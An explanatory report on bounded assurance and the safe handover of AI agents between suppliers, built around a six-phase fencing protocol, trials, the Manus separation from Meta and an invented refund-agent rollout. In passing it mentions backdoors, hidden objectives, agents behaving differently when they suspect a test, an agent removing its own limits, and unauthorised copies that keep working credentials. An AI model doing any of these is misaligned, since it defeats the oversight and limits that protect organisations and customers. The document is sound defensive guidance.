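### Whether ordinary buyers need more than limits

Bounded assurance means confidence that an agent's failures will stay within known limits, whatever causes them. The reasons to settle for it are largely practical. A retailer doesn't need to know whether a model has a hidden objective if the model can't pay large refunds, read card numbers or touch a disputed account. The same limits protect against a backdoor, a badly worded prompt or a model error. Thousands of other customers use a popular vendor's model, so someone else may discover a general fault first. A full audit could cost more than the agent saves,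 even if the vendor allowed one.

Critics of this view can point out that the limits cover only the dangers somebody listed, and the retailer had not listed duplicate refunds. Small permitted actions can add up to a large loss, and no software limit can recognise every piece of legal advice. When customers share a model, a single fault can reach all of them on the same day, including any whose backup agent runs on the same model. A model that a small seller has fine-tuned has few other users to discover its faults.

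Bounded assurance seems enough when the organisation could absorb the worst outcome the agent's limits allow and would notice it quickly. It is not enough for an agent that writes security software or administers a company's network, since that agent may be able to remove its own limits. If the organisation can't get deeper access to such an agent, it should reduce the agent's permissions or choose another supplier. It should also scan the weights of a fine-tuned model if the seller could profit from a backdoor, even when the model will do only modest work.

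### The refund agent: limiting the worst day

In the invented example, the retailer can use the new model only through the incoming supplier, so it can't scan the weights. It therefore calculates the most a misbehaving agent could cost. The agent handles about 2,000 complaints a day and may refund up to £200 on each order without approval. At worst, it could pay out £400,000 before anyone looked at the day's total.

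Refunds normally come to about £20,000 a day. Once the day's total reaches £30,000, the retailer has its payment system hold further refunds until a manager has looked at them. The system also pays refunds only to the card used to buy the item. This removes most of the reason to plant a backdoor, because an outsider can't send the money to their own account.

No such limit backs up the ban on legal advice. About 50 complaints a day raise legal rights, and a person reads ten of the agent's replies to them. On the day the retailer accepts the agent, it also asks the agent 40 past questions, ten times each, and saves the answers. It repeats this every month and calculates *d*. If the answers have changed by more than chance would explain, the incoming supplier has to find out whether it or its vendor changed something, and the retailer repeats the legal-advice test with unused questions.

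### What each level of access can support

Each level in the table includes the ones above it. A company that outsources work usually has the interface and can negotiate for the logs and configuration. An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself has the first four levels, but rarely the training records. An organisation that buys the company that trained the model can have all five.

| Access | Claims it can support | Claims it can't support |
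|---|---|---|
| Interface only | "On cases like these, the agent broke this rule less than once in 100 runs"; "the service's answers have changed since the test" | The agent behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Logs | "In recorded live work, the agent made no refund above £200 without approval" | The agent would also comply in situations that have not yet arisen |
| Configuration | "These instructions, permissions and filters were in force on this date" | The model follows the instructions that no software enforces |
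| Weights | "This is the file the developer signed"; "the scanner found no trigger of the kinds it can detect" | The model has no backdoor |
| Training records | "The recorded training data contains no examples of this behaviour"; "the records match the seller's description of the training" | The records are complete, and a skilled trainer hid nothing |

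## Switching over from the old agent to the new one

At the switch-over, the old deployment loses its authority to act and the new one gains it. Even an agent that has passed every test can do harm if the timing is slightly wrong, because both deployments may be able to act at once, or the new one may start before its limits are in place.

### Dangers of the switch-over

If the old agent still has working credentials when the new one starts, both may answer and pay the same customer. A limit that worked for one agent can also fail when two are running. For example, if each harness stops refunds at £10,000 a day, the two together allow £20,000.

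Tasks in progress during the switchover can run twice or not at all. Both can happen when ordinary scheduling software is restored to an earlier state. Bubble's *Changes to the way copying and restoring the scheduler works* describes a task that ran at 4 pm. At 7 pm, a user restores the scheduler to its state at 3 pm, when the task was still an hour away, so it runs again at 8 pm. If the task was a refund, the customer gets the money twice. In Hitachi's automation software, tasks that were waiting at the time of the backup come back cancelled, and someone has to register them again, according to Hitachi's *Notes on backup and restoration*.

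Business Central, Microsoft's software for accounts and orders, pauses every restored task until an administrator decides whether to run it (Microsoft, *Admins can handle scheduled tasks after a point-in-time restore*). Pausing tasks is the safest default for an agent too, because a person can first check what has already happened.

Messages that arrive while neither agent is running can also get lost. A reply in *Webhook Recovery After Outage*, a thread on Shopify's developer forum, says the shopping platform resends a failed message eight times over 24 hours. Every message would then still get through after a short pause, though late messages can arrive in the wrong order. Other services may not resend at all.

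A partial import can leave the new agent running without some of its limits, for example if its instructions and connectors load before its approval rules and saved exceptions. The receiving organisation should therefore load the limits first and give the agent its credentials last.

### A six-phase protocol

Zhao and Zhao designed their migration protocol to prevent these failures. It shuts out the old deployment (called "fencing") using an "authority epoch", a number that goes up at each handover. If the old deployment holds number 8 and the new one takes number 9, software that checks the number will reject anything still marked 8, including late replies.

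1. **Stop and fence.** The old agent takes no new work, and finishes or cancels what it is doing. The number then goes up.
2. **Checkpoint.** The software saves the agent's identity, memory, code version and unfinished tasks, and its place in each incoming message stream. Passwords and keys can stay behind, with only a reference to them in the saved copy.
3. **Validate.** Before changing anything in the new deployment, the software checks that the saved copy is intact and that the new deployment can do what the agent needs.
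4. **Bind.** The new deployment connects to its own services with its own credentials.
5. **Load state.** The software installs the memory and tasks, and accepts no work until everything has loaded. The agent starts new sessions instead of continuing the old conversation.
6. **Verify and resume.** After health checks, the new deployment takes the new number, finds out what happened to any action with an uncertain outcome, and continues the unfinished tasks.

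The sixth phase depends on the agent recording each outside action, such as a payment, under a unique reference before taking it. If the connection then fails, the agent can check with the other system whether the action happened, or resend the request under the same reference so that the other system ignores it if it is a duplicate. If the other system supports neither method, the agent must stop rather than risk repeating the action.

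#### The six invariants

An invariant is a condition that must stay true throughout the move.

| Invariant | What must stay true | How it protects constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent keeps its recorded identity and history | The record shows which agent the rules belong to |
| Memory | The new memory continues from the old one | Saved exceptions are not silently wiped |
| Body | The code, prompts, tools and policies stay the same version, unless someone separately approves a change | Written rules and coded checks survive |
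| Authority | At most one cooperating deployment can act for the agent | The two deployments don't both pay |
| Capability | Any ability the agent gains or loses is visible | Someone can notice a missing safeguard |
| Self-description | The name of a model, server or chat account doesn't replace the agent's own identity | The agent keeps the role its rules were written for |

The body invariant is hard to meet when an agent moves between organisations. An incoming supplier usually has to rebuild the harness, and under the protocol that code change would need its own approval. The protocol is therefore better suited to a company moving its own agent than to a change of supplier.

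#### When a capability is missing

Each task lists the capabilities it needs, and the software compares that list with what the new deployment offers. If something is missing, the software must stop the action rather than quietly substitute another service. In one of Zhao and Zhao's tests, a task needed an isolated workspace that the new deployment lacked, and the software rejected the task before anything happened. They also say that a new ability should need authorisation, so an agent doesn't gain it just because its new server has it.

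This rule can also protect constraints, but only those that somebody lists as requirements. A refund task can run without a content filter, so the software won't detect that an unlisted filter is missing. If the receiving organisation lists "a working approval service" as a requirement for every large refund, the agent can't pay one until the approval service is connected.

### What the trials showed

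Zhao and Zhao tested the protocol in three ways.

In the first trial, the agent moved from Codex to Claude, between a laptop and a desktop, and to a different chat service. Its records survived every change, but the trial did not test the most dangerous part of a switch-over because the agent had no unfinished task at the time.

The second trial did include unfinished work. An agent on a laptop sorted four records and saved the result, which the new deployment on a desktop used to calculate the totals. Each step ran once, and the laptop copy would not restart.

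In the third trial, the agent moved from Codex to another AI service, Muse, and back. All five ordinary round trips worked on the first attempt, as did a qualifying run and five comparison runs without a move. In another run, the researchers killed the Muse process before it replied. The task resumed from its saved point and finished once, and the software rejected an attempt to submit a reply under the old request.

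These results are encouraging but narrow. A method that failed 45% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding five times in a row. The tasks were simple sums without tools, and an operator supervised the Muse runs. The results leave out an earlier pilot that the operator had to rescue. Nobody interrupted the agent during an outside action, which is when a duplicate payment is most likely.

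Zhao and Zhao acknowledge two larger limits. An authorised replacement may act differently from the original, while an unauthorised copy may answer every question about its identity correctly. The protocol also can't stop a copy that still holds working credentials. Slack and Telegram don't check the authority number, and an ordinary payment system wouldn't either. To stop such a copy, the connected systems must reject it, usually because someone has revoked its credentials.

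The software hasn't been shown to recover automatically from every crash during an import, though its normal controls won't activate an incomplete import. A deployment also can't check that its counterpart on another machine is switched off, so a person has to confirm it. When two organisations are involved, they need to name that person in advance.

### Manus leaves Meta

Manus is a general-purpose agent that people use to research, write and build websites. Meta bought the company behind it on 29 December 2025, for $2 billion according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). China blocked the purchase on national-security grounds, according to Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026). Because of the separation, some users had to save their work before losing access to it, then load it again.

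| Date in 2026, Singapore time | Event |
|---|---|
| April | China orders Meta and Manus to undo the deal |
| Early June | Meta blocks Manus from its internal data; a memo tells Meta employees to move their Manus projects to Meta's own systems |
| 11 August | Manus announces the separation and opens its backup tool |
| 23 August, 7:59 am | The backup window closes |
| 23 and 24 August | Manus deletes the data; affected users have no access |
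| 25 August, 8 am | Restoration opens, with no deadline |
| 1 September | Manus announces that it is independent again |

Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) says that regulations in certain places required the company to delete data that some users had created since the purchase. Stanciuc's *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (2026) notes that the company had not said how many users this affected. Manus also said that customer support was closed during the two days of deletion.

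#### Who lost what

Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026) divided affected individual accounts into three types.

| Type | Which accounts | What Manus deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A | Older than the purchase, with unchanged user details, and either no active paid plan or one started before the purchase | Tasks created or updated since the purchase, and connector authorisations |
| B | The same, but with an active paid plan started since the purchase | The same data; Manus also cancelled and partly refunded the plan |
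| C | Created since the purchase, or with an email address or other user details changed since then | The whole account and everything in it |

Users could lose old work because of small changes they had made. Someone who joined in 2025 and changed their email address in January 2026 had a Type C account, so they could lose work from before the purchase. An old task was also deleted if its user had updated it since December.

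Only the team's owner could back up or restore the team's data. Members could export a readable copy of their own tasks, but couldn't load it back into Manus. If the owner had a Type C account, Manus deleted the entire team. The owner then had to restore their personal account, the team account and the team's data, in that order. A company whose team owner was on holiday for those 12 days, or had left, could have lost the team and its data. Any organisation preparing for a transfer should find out early who owns its accounts.

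#### Instructions, schedules and memory

The guides don't make clear whether a backup included the parts of Manus that limit what the agent does. The backup guide in Manus' *Service Change Overview* lists tasks, generated files and "configuration data", which it doesn't define. Neither that guide nor the restoration guide mentions project instructions, schedules or memory.

| Part | Was it covered? |
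|---|---|
| Project instructions | Probably. Manus' *Projects* uses "configuration" for a project's standing instructions and reference files |
| Schedules | Unclear. A separate guide told website owners to check their scheduled tasks after restoring, according to Botcrawl's *Manus Shutdown Will Take Customer Websites and Apps Offline* (2026) |
| Memory | Partly, it seems. Decisions made in a conversation should return with that task, but the guides mention no separate memory |
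| Connectors | Yes, but they came back switched off |

Schedules matter because they can limit what the agent does. Manus' *Introducing Scheduled Tasks 2.0* describes a setting called "skip confirmations", which lets the agent send or publish without asking. A user who had to recreate a schedule from memory could easily turn this on for work that used to need approval. A careful user would have copied every instruction and schedule setting before the deadline and paused the schedules, which Manus' *Scheduled Tasks* says users can do without deleting them.

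Keeping connectors off by default is good, since the agent can't act in a user's email or files until the user turns them on. But turning one on doesn't ensure that the agent's instructions were restored, so a user should read the restored instructions and schedules first. Correcting a reference file may not be enough, because Manus applies a changed file only to new tasks.

#### How the separation compares with the protocol

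The comparison shows which protections Manus's users had to supply themselves, although Manus was not moving them to a different agent and the law dictated some of its choices.

| Phase | What happened at Manus |
|---|---|
| Stop and fence | Affected users lost access at the deadline, but could keep working until then |
| Checkpoint | Users made their own backups, which didn't include later work |
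| Validate | The restoration tool checked that the files were complete and belonged to the right account |
| Bind | Connectors came back switched off |
| Load state | Users loaded their backups, and could complete this only once |
| Verify and resume | Users checked the results; websites did not make up scheduled runs they had missed |

The Manus switchover had the first two phases in the wrong order. Zhao and Zhao stop the agent before saving its state, so the state can't change after it is saved. Manus users saved first and could keep working, so anyone who forgot to make a final backup lost whatever they had done since the last save.

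Users could also restore their backups only after the original was deleted, so they could not test a backup beforehand or return to the original if the backup failed. In most transfers no law requires such early deletion, so the organisations can keep the old agent locked but intact until they have confirmed that the new one works.

### Giving the new agent authority in stages

An organisation can reduce the harm from a bad switch-over by giving the new agent its powers gradually. The agent can start with a small share of cases, low-risk types of case, small amounts of money, or actions that a person approves first. Each stage should last until an agreed number of cases have been checked, because a week with few cases may provide little evidence.

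The drawback is that both agents work at the same time, which fencing is meant to prevent. The solution is to assign each customer or order to only one agent. The connected systems should enforce this division, because a routing mistake could send the same case to both agents.

People should check the new agent's work more closely during these stages than they will later. Suppose a fault makes the agent break a rule in 5% of the replies where the rule applies, and there are 50 such replies a day. A reviewer who reads ten of them will see no breach on about 60% of days, compared with about 8% for a reviewer who reads all 50.

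Looking for errors finds repeated work but often misses dropped work, because a task that never runs leaves no log entry. The organisation therefore needs a list of expected tasks, such as the Monday report and the month-end refunds, to compare with the tasks that ran. Before the first live case, someone should set off each alert on purpose and check that it reaches the right person.

#### When to go back

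The organisations should agree in advance what will trigger a rollback to the old agent and who can order one. Otherwise, people who have worked for months on the new agent will be tempted to delay a rollback.

Rollback helps only if the old agent doesn't have the same fault. If a spending limit in the company's own payment system fails, either agent can overspend, so the company should stop payments instead of rolling back. Sometimes taking back one power or one type of case from the new agent is enough.

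A rollback is a second switch-over. Under Zhao and Zhao's protocol, the old deployment stays fenced once the new one is active, even if it reconnects. Before the old agent can resume, the new one has to stop, and the old one needs an up-to-date record of what happened while it was idle. Without that record, it may repeat refunds the new agent has already paid. It should also get new credentials, so that nobody has to keep the old ones active in case of a rollback.

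Rolling back also requires the old agent to be available. Its vendor may retire the model, or its supervisors may have moved to other jobs. The contract should keep the model and the supervisors in place until the rollback period ends, or the company should have enough trained staff to do the work by hand.

### The refund agent: the first month

In the invented example, the retailer pays the outgoing supplier to keep the old agent available for 30 days. It then moves orders to the new agent in stages, starting with those whose numbers end in 00 to 04.

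| Days | Complaints for the new agent | Refunds it may pay alone | What people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 5%, about 100 a day | None | Every reply, before it goes out |
| 4 to 10 | 25%, about 500 a day | Up to £50 | Every reply about legal rights, before it goes out, and 50 others |
| 11 to 30 | All, about 2,000 a day | Up to £200 | Every reply about legal rights, on the same day |
| From 31 | All | Up to £200 | Ten replies about legal rights a day |

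The retailer's order system records which agent is responsible for each order, and the payment system rejects refunds from the other agent. If an order has an open complaint when it is due to move to the new agent, the old agent finishes handling the complaint before the order moves.

By day 14, the old agent has 23 complaints left, mostly from customers who still have to send a photo. The retailer stops the old agent and moves these complaints to the new one by hand, with a note of anything the old agent promised. The connection failed during two refunds, so it is unclear whether they went through. The retailer checks the payment system and finds that only one did, so the new agent pays the other.

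Every refund request uses the retailer's complaint number as its reference. If each supplier made up its own references, the payment system couldn't recognise the new agent's request as a repeat of the old one's. Once the last complaint has moved, the retailer revokes the old agent's credentials.

The retailer and both suppliers have agreed what to do if something goes wrong.

| Warning sign | Response |
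|---|---|
| A refund above £200 without approval, or any refund on a held account | Stop all refunds, because the fault is in the retailer's own systems |
| Legal advice in four or more replies in one day | Send complaints about legal rights to the retailer's staff |
| A threat that reaches nobody | Have a person search each day's messages until the supplier fixes the filter |
| Two refunds for the same damaged item | Return to the previous stage |
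| A serious fault that nobody can explain within a day | Go back to the old agent, with new credentials |

The figure of four comes from the acceptance test, which gave evidence that the breach rate was below 1%. At a rate of 1%, 50 independent replies would include four or more breaches on about one day in 600, compared with about three days in four at a rate of 10%.

On day 17, reviewers find legal advice in five replies. The retailer's customer service manager sends those complaints to staff that afternoon, while the new agent continues with the rest. The incoming supplier finds that one of its engineers removed the sentence about customers who insist when shortening the prompt. The supplier restores the sentence, and the new agent gets these complaints back after it passes the legal-advice test again, on questions not used before.
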